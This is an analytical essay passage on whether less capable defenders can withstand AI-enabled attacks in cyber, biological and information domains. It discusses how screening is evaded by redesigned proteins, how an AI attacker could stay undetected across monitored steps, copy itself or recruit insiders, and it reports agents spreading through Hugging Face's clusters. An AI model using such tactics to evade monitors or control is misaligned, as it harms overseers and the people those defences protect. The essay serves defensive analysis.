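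Developers know of many more cases than victims do. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, and wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Such logs would help show how often agents reach outside systems without the owners noticing, but they would not cover criminals who run their own models. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented a fully autonomous ransomware attack in the same month, but ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to get paid, whereas an agent that only copies data can go unnoticed.

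## Who has the cost advantage in biological and information threats?

A virus that spreads from person to person multiplies at no cost to whoever released it, while defenders have to protect everyone it might reach. Attackers therefore have a larger cost advantage in biology than in computer security. But the main biological defences need little or no AI, so even if defenders have to spend far more than the attacker, they do not necessarily need an equally capable model. For information threats, AI has made false claims and rebuttals almost equally cheap to produce, and success may depend more on reaching the audience than on having the better model.

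### The price of an outbreak

Nobody can give a reliable price for causing an outbreak. In 2018, Canadian virologists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus not known to harm people, for about $100,000, not counting their training and laboratory. At the other extreme, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Well-funded attempts can also fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody with either.

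Estimates of the cost of defence vary less. In 2021, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, proposed $100 billion over ten. Even if an attack cost $1 billion, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost would be below 0.02, heavily in the attacker's favour.

Biological defence may still be worth its cost. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that price, a $100 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such pandemic by about 0.6 percentage points. It would also help against natural outbreaks. The poor cost ratio means that biological defence needs rich funders, usually governments. Whether it also needs frontier AI depends on how the defences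 work.

### How much AI helps a novice

Of the things an attacker needs, skill is the one AI seems most likely to reduce the need for. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on separate tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

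Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

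The models are also out of date. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, near the end of the trial. The results are a useful baseline, but they cannot show what a novice could do with a frontier model from late 2026. They also do not apply to trained biologists, who are better at asking a model the right questions and recognising a wrong answer. However, the trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves.

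### Screening orders for DNA

AI can design a protein, but someone still has to make it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Defenders can screen for threats at that step. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other dangerous sequences, and review any close match. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

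A guardian that screens gene orders against a list of dangerous sequences can be far less capable than the AI that wrote the order, because it only has to recognise a sequence that resembles one on the list. An order for a known toxin gene sets off the same alarm whether it comes from a frontier model or a student. But the method fails if a dangerous sequence no longer resembles anything on the list.

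Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested that weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI design software to rewrite harmful proteins so that the sequence changed but the protein might still work. They produced roughly 76,000 designs for 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They did not make any of the proteins, but submitted the designs to the developers of four screening tools.

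All four tools caught nearly all the original proteins. With the rewritten ones, two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most through, according to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Developers then updated three of the tools. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the four tools afterwards detected an average of 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. *Strengthening biosecurity screening for genes that encode proteins of concern* (Beckwith, 2025) adds that the updates did not cause many more false alarms.

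If each design had an independent 3% chance of getting past screening, an attacker who submitted 100 designs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of getting at least one through. But around 97 of the 100 would set off an alarm, exposing the attacker, provided that companies report suspicious orders to each other or to the authorities. Many of the designs that got through might not work. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory tests of harmless proteins and concludes that current design software cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it both works and evades screening.

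A follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the tools could still recognise the rewritten proteins when an order contained only short pieces of them. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the researchers warn that current screening will fail if design software becomes able to produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

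Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible, because only a small fraction of possible sequences produce working proteins, and suggests starting with toxins. No system that does this is ready for routine use. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* predicts that such a system will probably need the same kind of AI that threatens today's screening. If so, the parity claim would become more plausible for screening, but only for skill at predicting proteins, because a screening company would still not need a model that can also write software or plan a cyberattack.

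A more immediate problem is that some companies do not screen at all. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or laws on screening, and enforcing them would probably do more to close this gap than giving better models to companies that already screen.

### Defences against any pathogen

Some defences work even if nobody recognises the pathogen. An air filter traps particles whatever virus they carry, so it works equally well against a natural flu and an AI-designed virus.

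The amount of clean air matters, however. Suppose an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate in a well-mixed room, and only ventilation and filtering remove it. The level of virus in the air is then inversely proportional to the number of times an hour that clean air replaces the air in the room. Going from two air changes an hour to five, the minimum that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises aiming for, cuts the level by 60%.

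If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, all through shared indoor air, and the risk is proportional to the dose, then raising the rate of clean air from two to five air changes an hour cuts that number to 1.2. The outbreak still grows. It shrinks only above six air changes an hour, or above twelve for a virus that spreads twice as easily. A more capable attacker could therefore force defenders to buy more filters, but this defense would not need more capable AI.

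Portable air filters for a classroom typically sell for a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, 100 million of them would cost $30 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. They do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and people have to install them before an outbreak and keep them running. Many infections also happen at home, where few people would run a noisy machine all day.

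Far-ultraviolet light damages airborne microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. In laboratory tests at Columbia University in 2020, low doses inactivated 99.9% of two airborne coronaviruses. The lamps generally cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars. They also produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe. There is much less evidence on long-term exposure to the light than on short-term exposure.

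Respirators protect people whom cleaner air cannot, such as a nurse leaning over a patient. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask cuts the particles a person inhales by 90%. Reusable respirators cost roughly $30 each, so a stockpile for 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. But a respirator helps only while someone wears it properly, and few people can do that for weeks.

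Early-warning sequencing can give people time to use these defences. Laboratories read the genetic material in sewage or samples from travellers and look for any sequence that is growing exponentially. They do not need to know the pathogen in advance, which matters most when people can spread a disease long before they feel ill. The American wastewater programme, which mainly tests for known diseases, has cost roughly $125 million a year.

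Spending more on sequencing brings diminishing returns. Suppose infections double every three days, and reading ten times as much genetic material lets a laboratory spot an outbreak at a tenth of the size. A tenfold difference in size is about 3.3 doublings, so the warning comes about ten days earlier. Another tenfold increase in sequencing gains only another ten days. The software needs statistics to distinguish a sequence that is becoming more common from noise, but it doesn't need a frontier model. The earlier warning is of little use if there are no respirators to hand out.

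### Making and checking false claims

In information threats, the attacker's main advantage is volume. One person can produce a claim in five minutes that takes another an hour to check, and AI can now produce such claims far faster than any person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how fast champion debaters and AI models replied. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, at an average of 54 words, while the AI models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. In a typical 14-minute conversation, AI made about 37 checkable claims. A fact-checker who spent ten minutes on each would need more than six hours.

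AI can also check facts. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 95,707 claims from conversations between people and chatbots. Human fact-checkers could not have done this at a reasonable cost. A guardian that checks facts needs a competent model and good sources, and the sources probably matter more when the facts are recent or obscure.

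But a guardian that checks claims one at a time misses arguments that mislead with true statements. Some of the chatbots in that study argued for conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false. Even in the quarter of conversations where their claims were most accurate, they raised belief in the theories by about 11 points on a 100-point scale in two experiments and by five points in a third. A guardian would have to notice what the chatbot had left out, which takes a better understanding of the subject than checking a date or a number. So the parity claim is more plausible for judging whole arguments than for judging single facts.

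### AI that persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, the persuaders tried to change someone's view on a policy. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity that their firm had worked for. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus, and those who talked to AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

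AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. When researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

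Five to ten months later, the shift in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. The results are therefore strong evidence that unaided people would struggle to answer AI propaganda in a live text conversation, but much weaker evidence about how an election would turn out.

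### AI that corrects false beliefs

Models well behind the frontier can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

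The same researchers repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), removing possible causes one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points with GPT-4 and, in a separate group, by 14.6 points with the much newer GPT-5.2. In a control group that discussed an unrelated topic with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points. The newer model may be somewhat better at reducing belief, but the groups also differed, and the older model produced most of the effect.

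Facts accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Costello and colleagues conclude that people might do as well as AI if they had the same evidence available, which suggests that a large collection of evidence could make up for a weaker model.

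*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the result also holds when people think they are talking to a human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations of about seven minutes also worked soon after two major events, when there was little established evidence to draw on. Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in much of this research, so more replications by unrelated teams would be valuable.

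A dishonest chatbot can be about as persuasive as an honest one. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had the same model, with its safeguards removed, argue either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But when people whose belief had risen were given a correction immediately afterwards, their belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving them more sceptical than when they started. The persuader and the corrector were equally capable, so the experiment does not show whether a much weaker model could have reversed the effect.

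After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for a theory never raised it by as much as nine points. The posts were imaginary, but the result suggests that false beliefs may spread less easily than they form.

The number of people a correction reaches could matter more than any difference between models. Suppose propaganda raises belief by 13.6 points in a million people, and a correction lowers it by 19.2 points in everyone who sees it. If the correction reaches a tenth of them, average belief is still up by 11.7 points. It would have to reach about 71% of them to cancel the rise. An older model built into a popular search engine would therefore do more good than a frontier model that nobody consults.

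A provider can also stop its own models from misleading people. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote them, though Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. These safeguards don't require a separate guardian system, but a propagandist can switch to a model without them.

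### Detecting forgeries

A forged video is harder to rebut than a false claim because the dispute is about whether the evidence is real. Suppose a forgery costs $1 to generate and an expert charges $100 to examine it. The cost ratio is then 0.01, and no newsroom could afford to have every video examined. Software can examine videos for almost nothing, but it makes many mistakes.

Detectors that do well in the laboratory often do badly on real material. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used a collection of fakes that had circulated online in 2024. In earlier tests on that collection, three open-source detectors were right 61% to 69% of the time and the best commercial one 82%. Castaneda and colleagues reached 81% by tuning a simple, older method more carefully. That is a good result for an inexpensive detector, but it still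 misclassifies almost one item in five.

Such a detector is nearly useless for searching through ordinary uploads. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and the detector correctly classifies 82% of the fakes and 82% of the genuine ones. It catches 82 fakes but also flags 1,782 genuine videos, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. It would be more useful to a journalist who already had reason to suspect a particular video.

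Detectors also did poorly in other tests. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images and measured how often each one rated a fake as more suspicious than a genuine image. Guessing would score 50%. Fewer than half the detectors scored above 60%, and ordinary image compression made them worse. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that commercial detectors are much less accurate on real-world content than their makers' marketing suggests. Most of these results come from older fakes, so they do not show how well detectors perform against the latest generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) calls generated video the newest frontier for such tests.

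Detection has to keep up with generation because detectors look for traces that generators leave. A new generator leaves different or fewer traces, and a forger who has a copy of the detector can keep altering a video until it passes. Even matching the generator's capability might not be enough. If a forgery had no statistical differences from a genuine recording, no detector, however capable, could identify it from the picture and sound alone.

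### Signing what is genuine

Provenance avoids this race by proving where a genuine recording came from. Under C2PA, the leading technical standard, a camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key in a fraction of a second. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Forging the signature would require the secret key, which a better video generator does not help an attacker guess.

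Checking a signature only helps if the recording has one. Most cameras and phones do not sign their recordings, and many websites remove the signature when somebody uploads a file. A missing signature is therefore no evidence of forgery, and a forger can leave it off. This would change only if signing became so common that people distrusted unsigned material. They would then also distrust recordings from honest witnesses who had old phones or feared that a signature could identify them.

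A valid signature can also mislead. It shows which device or organisation signed the file, but it doesn't prove that the events shown took place. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. Attackers can also steal keys or exploit flaws in the device. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. Provenance works best for sources with a reputation to protect, such as a broadcaster or an election office, which can sign everything they publish and tell people to ignore unsigned material attributed to them.

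| Defence | Capability it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing DNA orders with known hazards | A database and specialised software | Misses proteins that resemble nothing on the list, and some companies may not screen |
| Predicting what ordered DNA does | A specialised biology model that may have to keep up with design software | Not ready for routine use |
| Air filters, far-ultraviolet light and respirators | No AI | People must buy them before an outbreak and use them during it |
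| Early-warning sequencing | Laboratory equipment and statistical software | Extra spending gains only days, and somebody has to act on the warning |
| Checking individual claims | A competent model with good sources | Misses true statements that mislead |
| Correcting false beliefs | GPT-4 was good enough in experiments, though not in a contest with a stronger model | Has to reach the people who were misled |
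| Detecting forgeries | A specialised detector that keeps up with generators | Many errors, and a perfect forgery would defeat any detector |
| Signed provenance | Ordinary cryptography | Most recordings are unsigned, and a signature does not prove that the content is true |

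## Can resources and institutions make up for lower capability?

Air filters and signed recordings protect people without anyone having to outthink an attacker. Some defenders have to deal with a smarter opponent directly, but they may have more people, computers and legal authority, and they know their own systems. Chess gives a rough idea of how much such advantages help, because a strong player can give a weaker one a chance by starting with fewer pieces.

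### Chess with a queen missing

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength from their past results. A player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is about 9%. *Superhuman intelligence already exists* (Stafford) puts the highest human rating ever at 2882 and the best programs' ratings above 3600. A gap of 718 points would give the human an expected score of about 1.6%, roughly equivalent to three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

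Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which a program started without its queen and its human opponents started without a knight. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three, the humans had 36 points of material and the program had 30. A master would normally expect to win easily with that advantage, but in about 300 fast games, with roughly three minutes per player, the program scored over 86% against strong masters.

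The program did less well when players got an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it this way, and one, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead by 20 to 14. It performed at about 2580 on the human scale for fast chess. The missing material had therefore lowered its rating by something like 1,000 points, but it was still too strong for an ordinary grandmaster.

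Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expects the program's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock. Experience also helped the human players. Xiong had practised in many one-minute games against versions that gave up a queen for nothing. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Blass describes playing his first seven moves from memory of earlier games. Defenders can likewise learn from repeated attacks if they survive them.

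The program wins largely because people make mistakes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that it plays the trickiest move rather than the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces, which probably works less well against other programs. A dependable guardian might therefore keep an advantage that a cleverer but more careless one would lose. The advantage can also shrink as the stronger side learns to play without the missing pieces. An older post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, predicted a rating of only 2300 to 2500 when the program gave up a rook, a slightly smaller handicap, though this was for slower games, which favour people.

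Real conflicts have fewer limits than chess, where both players see the whole board, take turns and cannot bring in new pieces. An AI agent on a network can hide, steal credentials, copy itself and act hundreds of times before anyone responds. But the defender also has options that a chess player lacks, such as cancelling the agent's passwords. A casual player could beat a chess program that started with only a king and a few pawns, and a guardian that controls the machines can sometimes impose a handicap that large.

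### Staying unseen for 32 steps

A weaker guardian gets many chances to detect the same attacker. AISI's simulated break-in "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's results, the best of seven models tested by March 2026 completed about 15.6 of them, and newer models have since finished one of AISI's simulated attacks.

If a defender has the same chance p of noticing each step, and the steps are independent, the attacker stays unseen throughout with probability (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of steps:

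| Chance of noticing each step | Number of steps | Chance that the attacker stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 3% |
| 5% | 32 | 19% |
| 1% | 32 | 72% |
| 5% | 10 | 60% |
| 1% | 64 | 53% |

A guardian that misses 95% of an attacker's steps can therefore still catch the attacker four times out of five. But a smarter attacker can make each step harder to detect by imitating normal work, or reach its goal in fewer steps.

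It can also make the chances of detection at different steps depend on each other. An intruder using an administrator's stolen login may look innocent at every step. Suppose half of attackers have such a disguise and never raise an alarm, while the defender notices 10% of the other attackers' steps. The defender still notices 5% of steps on average, but 52% of attackers now go undetected instead of 19%.

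The defender also has to notice early and act. If it has a 5% chance of noticing each step, its chance of noticing anything in the first ten steps is only 40%. At Hugging Face, several tools raised alerts that nobody connected in time.

The NCSC and AISI argue in their joint article on cyber defence that defenders have an advantage in their own systems. AISI says that organisations can prepare now to help them keep this advantage as AI improves. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, which summarises the argument, recommends recording normal behaviour and connecting signals from different tools to force attackers to be stealthier. Both measures raise the chance of noticing each step of an attack, and dividing a network into separate parts adds more steps. None of these measures requires a frontier model, though the summary warns that the advantage disappears quickly if basic security is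 poor.

The NCSC has warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, Futurescot reports. In response, it plans to supplement defenders' advantage on their own systems with Cyber Shield, a national defence system. Conventus Law describes Cyber Shield as using frontier AI, with the companies that develop frontier AI among the partners.

### More computing power from the same model

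In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended publishing the weights of powerful models. TIME reported his argument that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Like strategy stealing, this argument assumes that capability is roughly equal and that resources then determine the outcome.

More computing power lets a defender search more code, examine more alerts and run a model for longer. It helps most when the work divides into separate pieces and somebody can check the answers. It helps less when the model lacks a skill the task requires, which may be why GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack.

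Defenders also have to spread their resources. If a government has 1,000 times as much computing power as a criminal group and divides it equally among 10,000 hospitals, each hospital gets a tenth of what the group can use against any one of them. Fixing software that all the hospitals share would reduce this problem, but each hospital also has its own passwords, settings and old machines that have to be secured separately.

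Critics quoted by TIME raised other problems. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, pointed out that an attacker has to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, noted that some of the institutions with the most computing power are authoritarian states. He also warned that poorer countries would be much more exposed to AI-powered attacks.

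Zuckerberg returned to the argument in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that defenders would get more intelligence out of the same models and would sometimes have more advanced ones. He also proposed that developers give governments engineers and early versions of new models to secure critical systems. These additions strengthen the plan, but they would put some defenders ahead in capability too, which makes the plan weaker evidence against the parity claim.

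He also described a case in which greater resources would not be enough. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then match everyone else combined with about 1% of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg suggests that several companies might reach this point together and that most computing power should serve people's goals. But even 99% of computing power would only just match the AI, unless people's systems received the same improvements. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that models, including Meta's, had already hacked other companies, and asked how anyone could expect to control something far smarter.

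### Defences spread across society

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more faith in many different defences. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They restated the case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors depends on a single chokepoint, which a cheaper way of training models could remove. Resilience spreads protection over many places, whatever the source of the attack.

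Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, so attackers and defenders had the same tools, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such transitions can be painful, as when computer worms were new and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

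The precedent is good evidence that defenders can adapt when attackers get much better at finding flaws. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a fuzzer does not choose its own target or change its plan when blocked. Society was also able to learn from its mistakes after the early worms, which might not be possible after a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. Against biological attacks, they would track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. They accept that governments have invested too little in such measures. Restricting a few AI companies may take only an executive order, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The thousands of reported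 but unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing suggest how far such work can fall behind. An attacker can start using a new model immediately, without waiting for funding or approval.

### Short-term tools against a long-term planner

People who face a hostile AI will have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI systems with short-term ones. A short-term system produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term system follows a years-long strategy that nobody can confidently assess until it has played out.

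Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter less as the time horizon grows, because the world becomes too hard to predict. Better models have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but further ahead they do little better than simple rules. Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. If mental ability decided who led well, one might expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

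The Swedish figures cover only the range of human ability, and companies choose leaders for many reasons, so the figures are weak evidence about a much more capable AI. One reader objected that such an AI needs to find only one strategy that people can't counter. Chess also gives reason for doubt. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partners no longer add anything.

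A more serious difficulty is that an attack may not need a long-term plan. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours through a series of short technical tasks, the kind of work Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best at. Their argument is more persuasive for slow contests, such as competition between companies or political movements, where people have time to notice what an opponent is doing and respond.

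They also recommend using short-term systems to monitor other AI and to write software with proofs of security. A planner would gain little from better strategy if its opponents had already closed the routes it needed. Whether people can close those routes in time depends more on how technically skilled their tools are than on how well those tools can plan.

### Employing someone smarter than you

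Institutions already control people who know more than they do. A patient hires a surgeon, and shareholders hire a chief executive. Economists call the employer the principal and the person hired the agent. The agent may earn extra pay, called an agency rent, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argues that research on principals and the agents who act for them gives no reason to expect disaster from smarter agents. He was replying to Paul Christiano, who had described people gradually losing control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson points out that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses for the principal. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable ministers.

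Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who searched the same literature, replied that it mostly concerns a different situation, since they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts will enforce the contract, but a smarter AI might be dangerous because it thinks of an action nobody else has considered. Agency rents also don't measure what an agent later does with its money and influence. For example, if an employee saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the rent the employee collected was not unusually large.

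Hanson answered that anyone can dismiss any theory by questioning its assumptions, and that people who consider AI a special case should produce a model that shows why. Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument about what existing models show, because models that leave out a gap in ability cannot measure its effect. But this does not prove that the gap is dangerous. The history of child monarchs doesn't settle the question either. Edward V's protector took the throne from him in 1483 and became Richard III, but advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers.

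A guardian's ability to enforce penalties matters more than the size of the capability gap. Suppose an agent gains $1,000 by cheating if nobody notices, but gains nothing and pays a penalty if it is caught. If the guardian catches one cheat in ten, a penalty of $9,000 removes the expected profit. If it catches a smarter agent only once in 100 times, the penalty must be $99,000. A company or a person may fear losing that much, but it is unclear what an AI agent has to lose. Institutions may have to penalise its owner instead, but an AI running on stolen computers has no owner to penalise.

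Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions and easy coordination between agents. Both were present in the attack on Hugging Face. A weaker principal can address these conditions by keeping agents apart, storing logs where the agents cannot change them, and using systems from rival developers to check each other. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that the same problem arises when one AI delegates to another. Because a guardian AI is also an agent, its owner has to find some way of checking it.

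### How a smarter opponent can cancel the advantage

An institution loses its advantage in numbers if the attacking AI can copy itself. An attacker with a 19% chance of going undetected in one attempt has about an 88% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. The detected attempts would probably alert the defender, but perhaps too late if all ten happen at once. Copies need chips and electricity, so whoever controls the data centres can limit their number, unless the attacker has found unmonitored computers.

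Legal authority can stop a criminal group through a court order or an arrest, but seldom within 13 hours. Institutions can gain time by delaying large payments or limiting how many actions an account may take in an hour, and the extra time helps them as a longer clock helps a chess player. They have to introduce these measures before an attack and accept the daily inconvenience.

A capable attacker can also recruit people inside the institution. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation, and compare it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. But an attacker does not have to persuade any particular person. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of giving in, and any of them can open the system alone, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding somebody. If opening it instead takes two people, and the employees are split into 500 fixed pairs and decide independently, the chance that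 both members of at least one pair give in is about 1%. The risk is higher if a persuasive AI can deceive both members of a pair with the same story, because their decisions are then no longer independent.

Physical control of an AI system is of little use to an institution if switching the system off would do it too much harm. OpenAI could have stopped its hacking test in June, but let it continue. A hospital that depends on an AI system to run its wards would find it much harder to switch the system off. A regulator that uses a company's model to inspect the same company's agents may miss any flaw the model and agents share. If one developer got far ahead, even the police and the army might have no other AI good enough to check its systems. An institution can preserve some independence by keeping an older model on its own computers, practising how to work without AI and securing a legal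 right to carry out its own inspections, as international inspectorates do.

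## What do nuclear inspections show about weaker guardians?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no army and no nuclear weapons, yet it inspects the nuclear industries of states far more powerful than itself. It had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Its safeguards, which check that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons, cost roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget in the early 2020s. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They covered over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days each.

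The International Atomic Energy Agency has caught violations by governments with far greater resources than its own, but mostly where it had the right to inspect, and some governments continued after they were caught.

### How the agency checks a state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. To audit these declarations, inspectors take each facility's opening stock, add deliveries, and subtract shipments and the closing stock. Any remainder is unaccounted for. Inspectors also measure some of the material themselves to check the operator's figures.

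Measurement errors limit what this accounting can detect. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books could be out by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen anything. The agency therefore also seals containers so that opening them leaves a trace, and installs cameras that record what happens between visits. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to laboratories, where microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared.

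The IAEA has targets for how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should notice. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists it as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

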